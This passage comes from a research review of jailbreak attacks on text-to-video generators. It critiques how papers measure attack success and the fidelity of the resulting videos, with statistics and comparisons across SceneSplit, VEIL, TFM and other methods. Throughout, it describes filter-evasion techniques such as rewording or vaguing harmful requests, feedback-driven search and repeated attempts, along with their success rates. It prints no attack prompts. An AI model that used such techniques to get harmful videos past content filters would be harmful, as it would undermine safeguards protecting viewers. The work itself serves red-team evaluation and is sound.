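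*FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives each requirement its own rule about time. Some must hold throughout the clip, some at some point, and some until another event happens. The footballer's identity should hold throughout, and the paint has to cover the statue's face at some point. If the request also has a guard running towards him after the spraying, the guard must not start running before the spraying is over. The system scores a "throughout" requirement by averaging its confidence over the clip, and an "at some point" requirement by taking the highest confidence. It can also report when in the clip a requirement failed.

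Two features of FVScore would cause problems when scoring a jailbreak. It averages the requirements, so a clip with three of four elements would get 75% even if the missing one is the footballer. It also asks a model which failures viewers would find significant and drops the rest. If it drops every requirement, the clip gets a perfect score. Both choices make sense for rating how good an ordinary video looks to a viewer, but not for deciding whether a clip is a faithful success.

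The answer options should include "cannot tell", so that degraded videos are counted separately from off-target ones. It also helps to add a few questions about things not in the request, such as a dog. A model that answers yes to those is probably guessing. Reporting the share of clips that contain each element, as well as the share that contain all of them, shows whether an attack tends to lose the person, the act or the order of events.

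### How closely automatic checks match human ratings

Studies of ordinary videos give some idea of how far to trust such checks. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) compared Gemini and GPT-4o ratings of generated videos with human labels. *PhysVidBench* (2025) had a language model answer yes/no questions about physical common sense, such as whether objects behave as they should, from captions, and put the same questions to people who watched the videos. *VTR-Bench* (2026), which covers written text in videos, compared a vision-language model's yes/no answers with the majority answer of three people.

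| Study | Automatic check | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* | Overall rating by GPT-4o or Gemini | Correlation of 0.51 (GPT-4o) and 0.49 (Gemini) |
| *PhysVidBench* | Questions answered from a caption | Correlation of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the generator |
| *VTR-Bench* | Questions answered by a vision-language model | Same answer in 92.15% of 2,000 cases |

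A correlation of 0.51 means GPT-4o's ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ones. Some of the errors involve details that a request may depend on. For a prompt that asked for four friends, six sandwiches and two bottles of juice, Gemini gave the video 8 out of 10, while people gave it 1.5 out of 5. For a prompt that asked for a sign with particular words, Gemini gave a much lower rating than people did.

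The 92% is much higher, but it is a different kind of figure. If 90% of the correct answers were yes, a model that always said yes would agree 90% of the time. The test also favoured videos with legible text. Errors add up when a request has several required elements. With four elements and independent errors, all four answers would match the human majority for only about 72% of clips.

Other results are encouraging but less specific. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), which covers long videos and complex prompts, had three annotators score 5% of its videos and found strong correlations between their scores and its automatic measures of text-to-video alignment. Do and colleagues report that FVScore's correlation with human ratings of alignment was up to 17% higher than that of other evaluators. They also found that an earlier method based on formal logic correlated only weakly with human ratings, partly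 because it multiplies probabilities over many frames, which penalises longer videos more.

These studies tested general video generation, not jailbreaks. A model that reliably answers questions about picnics may refuse to describe gore, or describe it only vaguely. Liu and colleagues, and Li, Xu and colleagues, had people check whether videos were harmful, but not whether they matched the request. An attack study that reports fidelity needs human answers for a sample of its own clips, including harmless and off-target ones.

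### Asking people to match videos with requests

Human raters usually read the prompt before scoring how well a video matches it. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), annotators read the prompt, watched the clip and rated from 1 to 5 how well the visuals followed the description. *FETV* (2023) collected three ratings per video, using a five-point scale for overall alignment and a three-point scale for particular attributes. Rating attributes separately helps because a video could score 4 overall even if a requested person is missing. But reading the prompt first can mislead raters, who may recognise a footballer in a blurred figure only because they have just read about him attacking a statue.

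Blind matching avoids this. Raters watch the clip without seeing the request, then choose the description that fits best from a short list, which should include the request, several near misses and "none of these". For the footballer, the near misses could name another player, put the footballer beside a statue that somebody else has painted, or have the guard chase him before the spraying starts. Descriptions from other categories would be too easy to rule out. Without "none of these", an off-target clip could count as a match because the other descriptions fit even less well.

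Raters should see unlabelled clips from the competing attacks in random order, mixed with controls. Some controls should be faithful videos, and others should be near misses that lack exactly one requested element. If the request names a person, raters also need reference photographs of that person and of the people in the near misses, or they may fail to recognise someone the video depicts well.

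The controls show how often raters make mistakes, so their ratings can be corrected in the same way as a harm judge's. Suppose raters pick the full request for 90% of the faithful controls and 10% of the near-miss controls. If they pick it for 58% of an attack's harmful clips, the estimated share that is faithful is (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 60%. This estimate is reliable only if raters err as often on the attack's clips as on the controls. If the attack's off-target clips are blurrier or closer to the request than the near-miss controls, raters will mistake more than 10% of them for faithful clips, and the estimate will be too high.

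## What a request loses when it is reworded to pass a filter

The filter and the generator receive the same prompt, and the words that make the filter block it often also specify what the video should show. An attacker who softens those words may therefore get a video that lacks some of what was requested. For example, if a request for a named footballer spray-painting a statue is reworded as a man standing near a statue, the new prompt would pass almost any filter but would hardly ever produce the original scene.

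The table gives invented figures for one request at three levels of softening.

| Wording | Released | Harmful, given release | ASR | Faithful, given harm | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 80% | 8% | 90% | 7% |
| Partly softened | 50% | 50% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Very vague | 90% | 10% | 9% | 30% | 3% |

The vaguest wording has by far the highest release rate and the lowest rate of faithful success. Its attack success rate (ASR) is about the same as the plain request's. The plain request usually fails because the filter blocks it, whereas the vague one usually fails because the video doesn't show the harmful content requested.

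Different changes in wording tend to cause different losses, and each loss needs its own measure.

| Change in the wording | Likely loss | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The act becomes milder | The video is less harmful or harmless | The share of released videos with any harm, and how much harm those videos contain |
| A general description replaces a name or place | The video is off-target | The share of videos that show each required element |
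| The prompt becomes long, strange or hard to parse | The video is degraded | The share of videos for which raters answer "cannot tell" |

### Harmful frames before and after rewording

When a commercial system blocks a request, nobody outside the company can see the video it would have produced, so outsiders can't compare that video with the one from the reworded request. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) could make this comparison in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* because their generator, Self-Forcing, has no filter. (Yuxin Cao also led the study of frame order, *The Temporal Moderation Gap*.) Their paper is mainly about checking video that a service shows to viewers while still generating the rest, but one experiment tests what a request loses when it is reworded.

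Researchers generated videos for 374 harmful requests and separately had a model act as an input filter, which blocked 366 of them. The same model then had up to eight attempts to reword each blocked request so that it would pass, and succeeded for 154, or 42%. The videos from these 154 reworded prompts averaged 14.93 harmful frames out of 81, about a third of the 46.25 averaged by videos from the original requests.

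The average of 46.25 frames covers all 374 original requests, while the average for reworded prompts covers only 154. Pornography accounts for 73 of those 154, and plain requests for it produced more harmful frames than those in any other category. Weighting the published category averages to match the mix of categories in the 154 raises the average for the originals to about 48.8 frames, which lowers the share that survived rewording from 32% to 31%.

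The average combines two losses, which the published figures allow a reader to separate:

| | Plain requests | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 374 | 154 |
| Videos with at least one harmful frame | 292 (78%) | 52 (34%) |
| Average harmful frames in those videos | 59 | 44 |
| Average harmful frames in all videos | 46.25 | 14.93 |

Most of the drop comes from videos that contain no harmful content. The videos that were still harmful had only about a quarter fewer harmful frames than before. An attacker using this method would get past the input filter for 42% of the blocked requests, but would get a video with any harmful frame for only 14% (52 of 366).

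The rewording stopped as soon as the filter accepted a prompt, regardless of what the video showed. SceneSplit and T2V-OptJail use the videos as feedback, so their rewording probably removes less of the harmful content, and the one-third figure does not apply to them.

Cao, Ding and colleagues also wrote 150 requests that imply a harmful scene without naming the harm. The filter blocked 37% of these, and 31% of the videos were harmful. They compared these with 130 ordinary requests on subjects where violence or nudity might appear anyway, such as amateur boxing, and 24% of those videos were harmful. With samples of this size, the difference between 31% and 24% could be chance. When requests are this vague, much of the harm may come from the subject and the generator, regardless of what the prompt's writer wanted.

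### How far to trust the frame counts

The frame labels come from five automatic detectors. Four examine single frames: an image classifier for unsafe content, a nudity detector and two comparisons that use CLIP. The fifth, a video-language model, examines chunks of up to twelve frames. A chunk counts as harmful if any detector's score exceeds its threshold. Cao, Ding and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 1% of harmless chunks would trigger a false alarm.

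Fifty people then labeled 790 chunks as safe, arguable or harmful, without seeing the prompts or the automatic labels. Of the chunks that the detectors flagged, people considered an estimated 96% at least arguable but only 81% harmful. The detectors also missed about 17% of the chunks that people considered at least arguable.

These error rates may not hold for the 154 reworded prompts, because softer prompts probably produce more borderline footage, and the paper gives no separate rates for them. The true loss is smaller than measured if the detectors mainly recognise explicit material and so missed mild harm in the reworded videos, as they may have, but larger if they flagged many borderline scenes as harmful.

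The counts also depend heavily on the labeller. When a separate safety model, SafeWatch-8B, labelled the videos in the main test, the average for the plain requests fell from 46.25 harmful frames to 28.84. With a stricter threshold, chosen to match the detectors' false-alarm rate, the average rose to 61.29. The ratio of the counts for reworded and plain requests may be more stable than either count, but checking that would also require SafeWatch labels for the videos made from reworded requests.

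All these labels concern harm alone. Some of the 52 harmful videos may show something quite different from the original request.

### Two experiments that trade fidelity for success

In tests on Open-Sora, Liu and colleagues varied how much weight T2V-OptJail's search gave to passing the filter and to keeping the video's caption close to the request. More weight on passing the filter raised the attack success rate and lowered the similarity score, while more weight on the caption match did the opposite. They plot the results but describe only their direction in the text, so the size of the trade-off is hard to judge.

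The fall in similarity is more informative than most of the study's similarity scores. The study substituted black videos for blocked attempts, so if more weight on passing the filter led to more releases, the average should have risen. Since it fell, the released videos must have matched their requests less well.

However, an attack can sometimes raise its ASR without lowering similarity. Adding small variations of each candidate prompt to the search raised the ASR on Open-Sora from 61.1% to 67.1% and the similarity score from 0.266 to 0.269. Running more rounds of the search also improved both, up to a point. The trade-off appears when an attack directs the same effort at different goals, but a better search can improve both measures.

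The second experiment tested heavier paraphrasing in SceneSplit on Veo 2.

| SceneSplit version | ASR | Requests that succeeded, out of 220 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | 172 | 0.5308 |
| Heavier paraphrasing | 80.9% | 178 | 0.5051 |

Heavier paraphrasing raised the ASR by the equivalent of six requests. That difference could easily be chance if, for example, heavier paraphrasing succeeded on 20 requests where the standard version failed, and failed on 14 where the standard version succeeded. When only the language model writing the prompts changed, the total ranged from 168 to 173.

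The drop in similarity, 0.0257, is more likely to be real because it is an average over many videos. It is also fairly large. In DIVA's tests, which used the same captioning model, similarity differed by only 0.145 between an unrelated starting image and a purpose-made one. But the average includes harmless videos, so it would also fall if heavier paraphrasing let more mild videos through before each success, even if the successful videos stayed as faithful as before. Lee and colleagues conclude that over-paraphrasing makes videos drift from the original intent, which is plausible, but comparing only the successful videos would test this better.

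They also tested paraphrasing on its own, with one attempt per request and no search. Compared with the benchmark's prompts, the ASR fell from 33.1% to 30.0% on Veo 2 (seven fewer requests) and rose from 40.9% to 42.7% on Hailuo (four more). Softer wording alone therefore did little to raise the ASR. Perhaps more prompts passed but a smaller share of the videos was harmful. For example, if the release rate on Veo 2 had risen from 50% to 75%, the share of released videos that were harmful would have fallen from 66% to 40%. Without the release rates, a reader can't tell whether this happened or whether the paraphrases failed to get past the filters.

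### People and characters who lose their identity

A name carries a lot of information in a few words. If an attacker replaces a footballer's name with his age, build and hair colour, the description fits thousands of men, and nothing in it tells the generator which one is meant. A longer description fits fewer men but may also make the footballer easier for the filter to identify.

Lee and colleagues concede that SceneSplit can lose the identity of a public figure or copyrighted character. They left both categories out of their tests, so they did not measure how often this happens.

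Including the two missing categories could have noticeably lowered SceneSplit's average attack success rate on Veo 2, which is 78.2% over 11 categories. The average over all 13 would have been 72% if SceneSplit had succeeded on 40% of requests in each missing category, and 66% if it had failed on all of them.

The same loss may affect categories that the study did include, where it would not show up in the ASR. For example, requests about political sensitivity or misinformation often depend on a particular politician or place.

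Other attacks may preserve identity better. T2V-OptJail's ASR for public figures was 96% on Pika and 92% on Open-Sora, but 52% on Kling and 32% on Luma. Its two printed examples stay much closer to the wording of the request than SceneSplit's prompts. Since harm in this category requires a recognisable face, the higher scores suggest that many videos showed a public figure, though not necessarily the one requested.

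### "Unsafe" examples with mild content

Lee and colleagues publish the adversarial prompts behind their example videos. One, presumably for misinformation, describes a famous volcano that starts to smoke while people leave a village below it, with no injuries or destruction. The video could still mislead people who took it for news footage, and GPT-4o must have scored it at least 60 out of 100, but it is much milder than the gore that the word "unsafe" may suggest.

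Whether the rewording weakened this video depends on the original request. The clip may be completely faithful to a request for a false report of an early eruption, but it lacks most of the content of a request for a catastrophe that buries the village. The prompt printed with the example is the adversarial one, so a reader can't compare it with the original. The clip counts as a success in the ASR either way.

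Rewording can also make a request more harmful. In one of the two examples printed for T2V-OptJail, the adversarial prompt describes a more explicit act than the original request does. A video of that act would score higher for harm but would not match the request. A scorer who assumes that rewording can only soften a request would miss this mismatch.

For each example, a paper should describe the request briefly and neutrally, then list which required elements appear in the video and which are missing. It can do this without printing the adversarial prompt.

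### Degraded video and weak generators

Rewording may cause a degraded video, but generators also produce distorted or incoherent clips from ordinary prompts. *SafeGen-Bench*, which pairs its prompts with starting images, reports results relevant to both causes.

Its quality score measures how closely a video matches the text prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any attack, the five generators averaged between 46.9 and 66.8. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo, which scored lowest, also had trouble with an ordinary prompt for a woman dancing. A low score after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack made the video worse, unless the same generator scored higher with the original prompt.

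The benchmark then altered the prompts in two categories, self-harm and misinformation, by translating them or applying an automated rewording method. It tested both versions on three open-source generators, giving 12 comparisons with the original prompts. Quality fell in ten of them. The harm score, an average rating by GPT-4o, fell in the same ten and rose in the other two. On average, quality fell by about 5 points for self-harm and 17 for misinformation.

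A translated prompt can keep its full meaning for a human reader even when the generator interprets it incorrectly. Some of the loss in these tests may therefore come from the generator's limited language ability rather than from vague or mild wording. Training the generator on more languages could reduce that loss, but it would not restore details that the attacker removed from the prompt.

A text filter caught 35% of the original self-harm prompts, 9% of the translated ones and 13% of those from the automated method. Multiplying the share that passed by the average harm score roughly estimates what an attacker would gain with that filter in place. This assumes that blocked prompts would have been as harmful, on average, as the ones that passed.

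| Generator | Original prompts | Translated | Automated rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| CogVideoX | 46 | 29 | 35 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 24 | 34 | 30 |

On CogVideoX, the attacker would do better with the original prompts, even though the filter blocks more of them. The filter blocked none of the original misinformation prompts, so altering them reduced quality without getting any more of them past the filter.

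To separate damage by the attack from the generator's own limits, a scorer can send the plain request and the adversarial prompt to the same generator with all filters off, several times each. Suppose the results for the footballer and the statue are as follows:

| Outcome | Plain request | Adversarial prompt | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 60% | 25% | −35 |
| Harmful but off-target | 15% | 30% | +15 |
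| Degraded | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| Harmless | 10% | 25% | +15 |

A fifth of the videos made with the attack are degraded, but the generator produces almost as many degraded videos without it. Rewording the request mainly leads to wrong or missing content and milder scenes.

Nobody outside the company can run this test on a commercial system. The closest substitute is to send a harmless request with the same structure, such as the gardener and the overflowing pot, both in plain wording and after the same kind of rewording. If the gardener or the overflow is missing more often from the reworded version's videos, the rewording itself causes some of the loss. This comparison may underestimate that loss, because a harmless request contains nothing to hide from the filter.

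### The same problem in text models

Researchers who study chatbot jailbreaks met this problem earlier. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that many attacks scored well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. Most earlier automatic judges had given too much weight to whether the chatbot was willing to answer. A judge using the StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, also scores the content. It records whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is.

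The 2024 study then tested whether the attacks themselves made answers worse. It applied them to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to harmless questions. In both cases, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals lowered the quality of the answers. For text-to-video, the equivalent tests would be to run the reworded requests on a generator without filters and to reword harmless requests in the same way.

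*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) expresses the loss as a share of what the model could do before:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

It counts only answers from successful jailbreaks, so refusals don't affect the result, and it uses questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. In the invented table for the footballer, where no filter blocks anything, the equivalent loss of faithful videos would be (60 − 25) / 60, or 58%.

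In text models, the loss seems to shrink as the models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured average losses of 30% to 40% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0% to 25% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the benchmark. Better video generators may likewise cope with strange wording that confuses the open-source models in *SafeGen-Bench*.

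Video generators are less likely than chatbots to recover what a reworded prompt leaves out. A capable chatbot can infer what a disguised question means and answer it in full using information from its training. A video generator mostly depicts what the prompt describes, so if the rewording removes a footballer's name, the generator has to guess which player to show. A language model that rewrites prompts before generation, as Veo's does, might guess better, but it might also make the scene safer.

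The jailbreak tax is also harder to calculate for video than for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. A clip can be partly right, for example by showing the requested man but the wrong act. A wrong answer to a technical question is usually useless to the person who asked, but a blurred or off-target clip of a beating may still distress whoever sees it.

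## Comparing attacks and checking published claims

Attack papers usually support their headline figure with a table in which the new attack beats older ones. The comparison is fair only if every figure measures the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues find that many such comparisons use figures that measure different things or rely on measurements with low validity. Both faults occur in the video studies.

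### The same prompts on Kling in three papers

DACA, an attack built for image generators, had an ASR of 7.3% on Kling when Liu and colleagues tested it and 33% when Chen and colleagues did. The ASR of the benchmark's unmodified prompts varied much less across three papers.

| | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 Master |
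| Requests | 700, drawn at random | 220, drawn at random | 700, drawn from a cleaned set |
| Categories | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-4o's rule for harm | The benchmark's own rule | Score of 60 or more | Any unsafe frame |
| Attempts per unmodified prompt | Not stated | Apparently one | Not stated |
| ASR, unmodified prompts | 29.3% | 37.2% | 35% |
| ASR, DACA | 7.3% | Not tested | 33% |

The Kling version, the requests and the rule for judging harm all changed between the two DACA tests, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed to the rise in ASR. A more lenient judge should have raised the ASR of the unmodified prompts as well, but that rose by only about 6 points while DACA's rose by about 26, so something must have affected DACA in particular. The older Kling may have been better at blocking DACA's wording, or DACA may have worked poorly on the gibberish in the uncleaned requests.

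The two teams may also have run DACA differently. Chen and colleagues cite two papers for it, the one by Deng and Chen and a 2024 paper that spells out the acronym another way.

The choice of categories also affects the comparison. On the 11 categories that Lee and colleagues used, the unmodified prompts in the TFM study average 42.5% on Kling instead of 35%, so the two papers agree less on Kling than their totals suggest. For illegal activities, the rates are 20% in one paper and 74% in the other. On Hailuo, the same adjustment raises the TFM average from 33% to 38.5%, closer to Lee and colleagues' 40.9%.

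Some of these causes could still be separated without access to the old systems. If a team kept its videos, it could score them again using the other team's rule for judging harm. Any change in the ASR would then come from the rule alone.

### VEIL's results in its own paper and in TFM's

*VEIL* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack whose prompts avoid explicitly harmful wording. It is the strongest competitor in the TFM paper. VEIL does much worse in that later paper than in its own, although the two papers have the same first two authors, in reverse order, and describe the same four commercial systems, clip length and way of selecting 700 requests.

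| System | VEIL, in its own paper | VEIL, in the TFM paper | TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse V5 | 52% | 45% | 52% |
| Hailuo 02 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 52% | 44% | 45% |

The TFM abstract claims an improvement of up to 12% on commercial systems, which is its 12-point lead over VEIL on Hailuo. That lead disappears when TFM is compared with VEIL's original result. In the same comparison, TFM would also tie VEIL on PixVerse and trail it by 9 points on Kling and 7 on Seedance.

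Chance is unlikely to explain why VEIL's results are lower in the TFM paper than in the VEIL paper. Both papers report VEIL's results for 14 categories on four systems, which gives 56 figures. In the TFM paper, 39 of these are lower, 17 are identical and none is higher. If the test had been rerun under the same conditions, some figures would have been higher by chance. One possible reason for the gap is that Chen and colleagues let VEIL generate fewer videos per request. It can generate up to nine, and they do not say how many they allowed.

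By contrast, 165 of the 168 category figures for the other methods (unmodified prompts, DACA and a third method) are the same in both papers. Yet the papers describe different rules for judging harm. Ying and colleagues gave the judge one frame per second and asked for an overall verdict, while the TFM study used two frames per second and counted a video as harmful if any frame was unsafe. Applying a new rule would almost certainly have changed more than three figures, so the TFM study probably reused the earlier results. If so, its table compares TFM with methods judged by a different standard.

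VEIL's ASR also varies within its own paper. On a subset of 210 requests, the attack at its default settings scored 38% on PixVerse, 48% on Hailuo, and 34% on both Kling and Seedance. These figures are 12 to 24 points below the main results, and the 24-point gap on Kling is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

One explanation is that the smaller test used a stricter measure. When Ying and colleagues removed fidelity to the request from the goals of VEIL's search, the ASR on this subset fell to between 0% and 2%. A search for harm alone should still find many harmful videos, so the test may have counted only those that matched the request. The paper calls this figure the "targeted ASR" but doesn't define the term. If this reading is right, the targeted rate was 59% to 80% of the headline rate, depending on the system. The ASR could also have fallen because the search stopped too early,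 at videos that were only mildly harmful.

VEIL provides better evidence of filter bypass than SceneSplit. On three open-source models without filters, it raised the attack success rate by only 3 to 6 points over unmodified prompts, compared with 18 to 27 points on the commercial systems. SceneSplit's gain was about the same with and without filters. VEIL's gain on the open models was small partly because unmodified prompts for pornography and gore already succeeded at least 98% of the time there, which left little room for improvement.

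### Success within several attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly will succeed on more requests than one who gets a single try. The formula for repeated false alarms, 1 − (1 − f)^n, also applies to successes, where f is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. At 20% per attempt, it gives 67% for five attempts and 96% for 15. Real rates rise more slowly because some requests almost always fail. In the study by Cao and colleagues, unmodified prompts for sequential actions succeeded in 12.5% of individual videos. Generating four videos per request, without rewording the prompt, produced at least one success for 32.7% of requests, compared with the 41% the formula predicts.

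Lee and colleagues report SceneSplit's ASR at several limits:

| Attempts allowed per request | Veo 2 | Hailuo | Luma Ray2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 56.4% | Not reported |
| Up to 5 | 60.9% | 72.3% | 61.8% |
| Up to 10 | 73.6% | 83.2% | 72.7% |
| Up to 15 | 78.2% | 84.1% | 77.2% |

On Veo 2, the unmodified prompts reached 33.1% with one attempt each. SceneSplit therefore leads by about 10 points when both get one attempt, and by 45 points when SceneSplit gets up to 15 attempts and the unmodified prompts still get one.

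The extra 35 points don't all come from repetition, since SceneSplit also uses feedback from failed attempts. When Lee and colleagues replaced this feedback with a fresh rewording each time, five attempts gave 46.4% instead of 60.9%. In another test, which allowed up to 15 attempts, removing the store of previously successful patterns lowered the ASR from 78.2% to 69.1%. Both tests suggest that the method contributes. But nobody gave the unmodified prompts 15 attempts, so the share due to repetition remains unknown.

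The published attempt counts are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues report an average of 2.50 attempts for the version limited to five. That version failed on 86 of 220 requests, which should have used 430 attempts, and its 134 successes needed at least one each, so the average should be at least 2.56. Either the average leaves something out or one of the figures is wrong, so the 5.54 attempts reported for the full attack are uncertain too.

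The appropriate limit depends on the attacker. The full attack took an average of 323 seconds per request, so a determined person could easily make 15 attempts. For someone who gives up after one attempt, the relevant figure is 42.7%. Papers can cover both cases by plotting the ASR against the number of videos generated, with a curve for each attack and one for the plain requests.

### RPG-RT with the same limit

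Lee and colleagues did match the limit for RPG-RT, an attack on image generators that they adapted to video, allowing it 15 modifications per prompt. RPG-RT also needs fine-tuning for the system it attacks, and they fine-tuned it only on Veo 2 because generating videos is expensive.

| System | RPG-RT | SceneSplit | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | 61.8% | 78.2% | 16 |
| Kling 1.0 | 57.7% | 78.6% | 21 |
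| Luma Ray2 | 52.3% | 77.2% | 25 |
| Hailuo | 55.9% | 84.1% | 28 |
| Sora 2 | 34.1% | 68.6% | 35 |

SceneSplit's lead over RPG-RT is smallest on Veo 2, at 16 points. This is the fairest estimate of its advantage, because Veo 2 is the only system where both attacks could adapt to the target. On the other four systems, SceneSplit could still learn from each system's responses, while RPG-RT relied on what it had learned from Veo 2.

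This comparison is much more informative than the one with unmodified prompts. It also shows why "the same number of attempts" needs a definition. Fine-tuning RPG-RT also required generating videos, which don't count towards its 15 modifications. SceneSplit likewise benefits from attempts on earlier requests, because it stores the patterns that succeeded.

### Sampling error

Even two studies with identical methods would get different figures, because each tests only a sample of possible requests. For an ASR of p measured on n requests, the usual 95% margin is

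1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For SceneSplit's 78.2% success rate on 220 requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.782 × 0.218 / 220), or about 5.5 points, which gives a range of roughly 73% to 84%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a new random starting prompt for each request, they got 77.3%, well within that range. The margin doesn't cover a judge's errors, and the formula assumes the requests are independent, although SceneSplit reuses patterns from earlier successes.

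The results for single categories are far less certain, because with 20 requests per category, one more success changes the rate by 5 percentage points. The ranges below use the Wilson method, which still works when the rate is 0% or 100%.

| Successes out of 20 | ASR | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

SceneSplit's 100% attack success rate for violence on Kling is compatible with a true rate of 85%. In the repeated test on Veo 2, the attack success rate for misinformation fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of only two requests.

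Sampling error may also explain much of the difference between the two results for unmodified prompts on Kling 1.0. They differ by 7.9 points, and the margin of error for comparing samples of 700 and 220 is about 7.2 points. But VEIL's two results on Hailuo differ by 12 points, and the margin there is only about 5. With 700 requests, an unreported difference in set-up can easily affect the result more than chance does.

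TFM's lead over VEIL on Seedance, 45% to 44%, is the clearest example of a difference too small to interpret. If the two attacks had been tested on separate sets of 700 requests, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 points. Because both used the same requests, a paired test, which uses only the requests where one attack succeeded and the other failed, can be more precise.

TFM's one-point lead over VEIL is seven requests. It would be statistically significant only if VEIL succeeded on at most one request that TFM failed, and TFM on at most eight that VEIL failed. VEIL leads in three categories by a total of four requests, so it succeeded on at least four that TFM failed, and TFM's overall lead is not statistically significant.

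The printed averages may be wrong, however. The category results in the same table average 47.9% for TFM and 45.9% for VEIL, a lead of 14 requests. Whether 14 is enough depends on how often the attacks disagreed:

| TFM alone succeeded | VEIL alone succeeded | Could chance explain the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | Just unlikely enough to rule out at the usual 5% level |
| 120 | 106 | Easily |

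Chen and colleagues do not publish these counts. Cao and colleagues publish them for their own search. Of 123 requests, 18 succeeded only with the search and 9 succeeded only with the unmodified prompts. If the two methods were equally effective, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so Cao and colleagues do not claim that the search is better.

Sometimes the total number of successes for each attack is enough to show that the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. On Veo 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 36 more requests than RPG-RT. Even if their successes overlapped as little as the totals allow, SceneSplit alone would have succeeded on 84 requests and RPG-RT alone on 48. If the two attacks were equally effective, a gap that large would occur only about twice in a thousand trials.

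### What makes a claim too high or too low

Many of the problems in these papers make a new attack look stronger than it is, but some work the other way.

| Too high | Too low |
|---|---|
| The new attack gets more attempts than its competitors | The test allows fewer attempts than a real attacker would make |
| The competing attack runs in a weaker form than in its own paper | The generator can't depict what the request describes |
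| The search keeps a lucky video, and the study counts that same video | The judge misses harm that lies in sound or motion |
| The test omits categories where the attack is weak | The requests contain gibberish that no video could match |
| The headline gives the best of several results, as in "up to 12%" | The log counts server faults as blocked attempts |

A generator's limits can keep the rate of harmful videos low even without a filter. On Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, which have no filters, Ying and colleagues found harm in only 4% to 8% of videos from unmodified requests about public figures, and in 2% to 4% for copyright. The rates on the four commercial systems were similar, at 6% to 10% and 0% to 4%, so they don't prove that the commercial filters are strong. The models may have been unable to produce a recognisable face or character, or the judge may have failed to recognise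 it. As generators improve, these rates could rise without any change to the filters or the attacks.

Counting every harmful video as a success exaggerates the attacker's control, because some of those videos may not show what the attacker requested. Counting only the ones that do understates the harm reaching the public.

The choice of categories can also raise or lower the average. In the TFM study, leaving out public figures, copyright and coherent context raises the average for unmodified prompts on Kling from 35% to 42.5%. But for T2V-OptJail on Kling, leaving out the same three categories lowers the average from 37.9% to 34.4%, mainly because Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 70% for copyright. A reader who corrects for missing categories has to look at the results for the specific attack.

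### Checking fidelity when researchers withhold the clips

Researchers have good reasons not to publish harmful videos. Cao and colleagues release neither the harmful prompts nor the clips, and Lee and colleagues blur the example frames they print. But judging fidelity requires comparing the video with the request, so outsiders can't check it from an ASR and a few blurred frames.

Labels can fill much of this gap. A study could publish one row for every request, with the benchmark's identifier in place of the wording, and state how many raters found each required element. For the footballer who sprays paint on a statue before a guard runs towards him, a row might read:

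| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 |
| Outcome | Released |
| Judge's harm score | 80 out of 100 |
| Raters who found the clip harmful | 3 of 3 |
| Footballer recognisable | 0 of 3 |
| He sprays the statue | 3 of 3 |
| Paint covers the face | 3 of 3 |
| Guard starts running afterwards | 1 of 3 |

A reader can tell from this row that the clip is harmful but off-target, without seeing it or learning how the attacker obtained it. Raters should mark the spraying as present if anyone does it, so that a missing footballer isn't counted twice. The same rows would also allow the paired tests described above.

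Blurred frames are less useful for checking a claim. They may show that a clip has two people and a statue, but they hide faces, lettering and injuries, which are often the details in dispute. If only part of the picture is harmful, blurring just that part lets readers check more of it. Researchers should also choose the frames at random, because readers can learn little about the rest from the clearest examples.

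Researchers can provide stronger evidence by letting an independent team view the clips under controlled conditions. They would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every video file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The independent team would then choose a random sample of videos labeled successful and unsuccessful, confirm that the files match their codes, and rate them. If the team checked 60 videos labeled successful and agreed with the label on 54, the confirmation rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%.

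The raters should again work blind, and they need a warning about the content, limits on how much they watch, and the right to stop. Researchers can withhold videos from publication and still have people check them. In the study by Cao and colleagues, 110 people provided 3,555 ratings of clips that readers of the paper can't see, although they rated only harm, not fidelity.

Some material is illegal to possess or share, even for research. Researchers can't offer controlled access to clips of such material, so claims about the clips will be harder to verify.

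### A checklist applied to SceneSplit's 78.2%

The ICLR 2026 version of the SceneSplit paper by Lee and colleagues gives an ASR of 78.2% on Veo 2 in its abstract. The questions below are in the order a reader should ask them, because a problem with an early one can make the later answers irrelevant.

| Question | Answer for the 78.2% |
|---|---|
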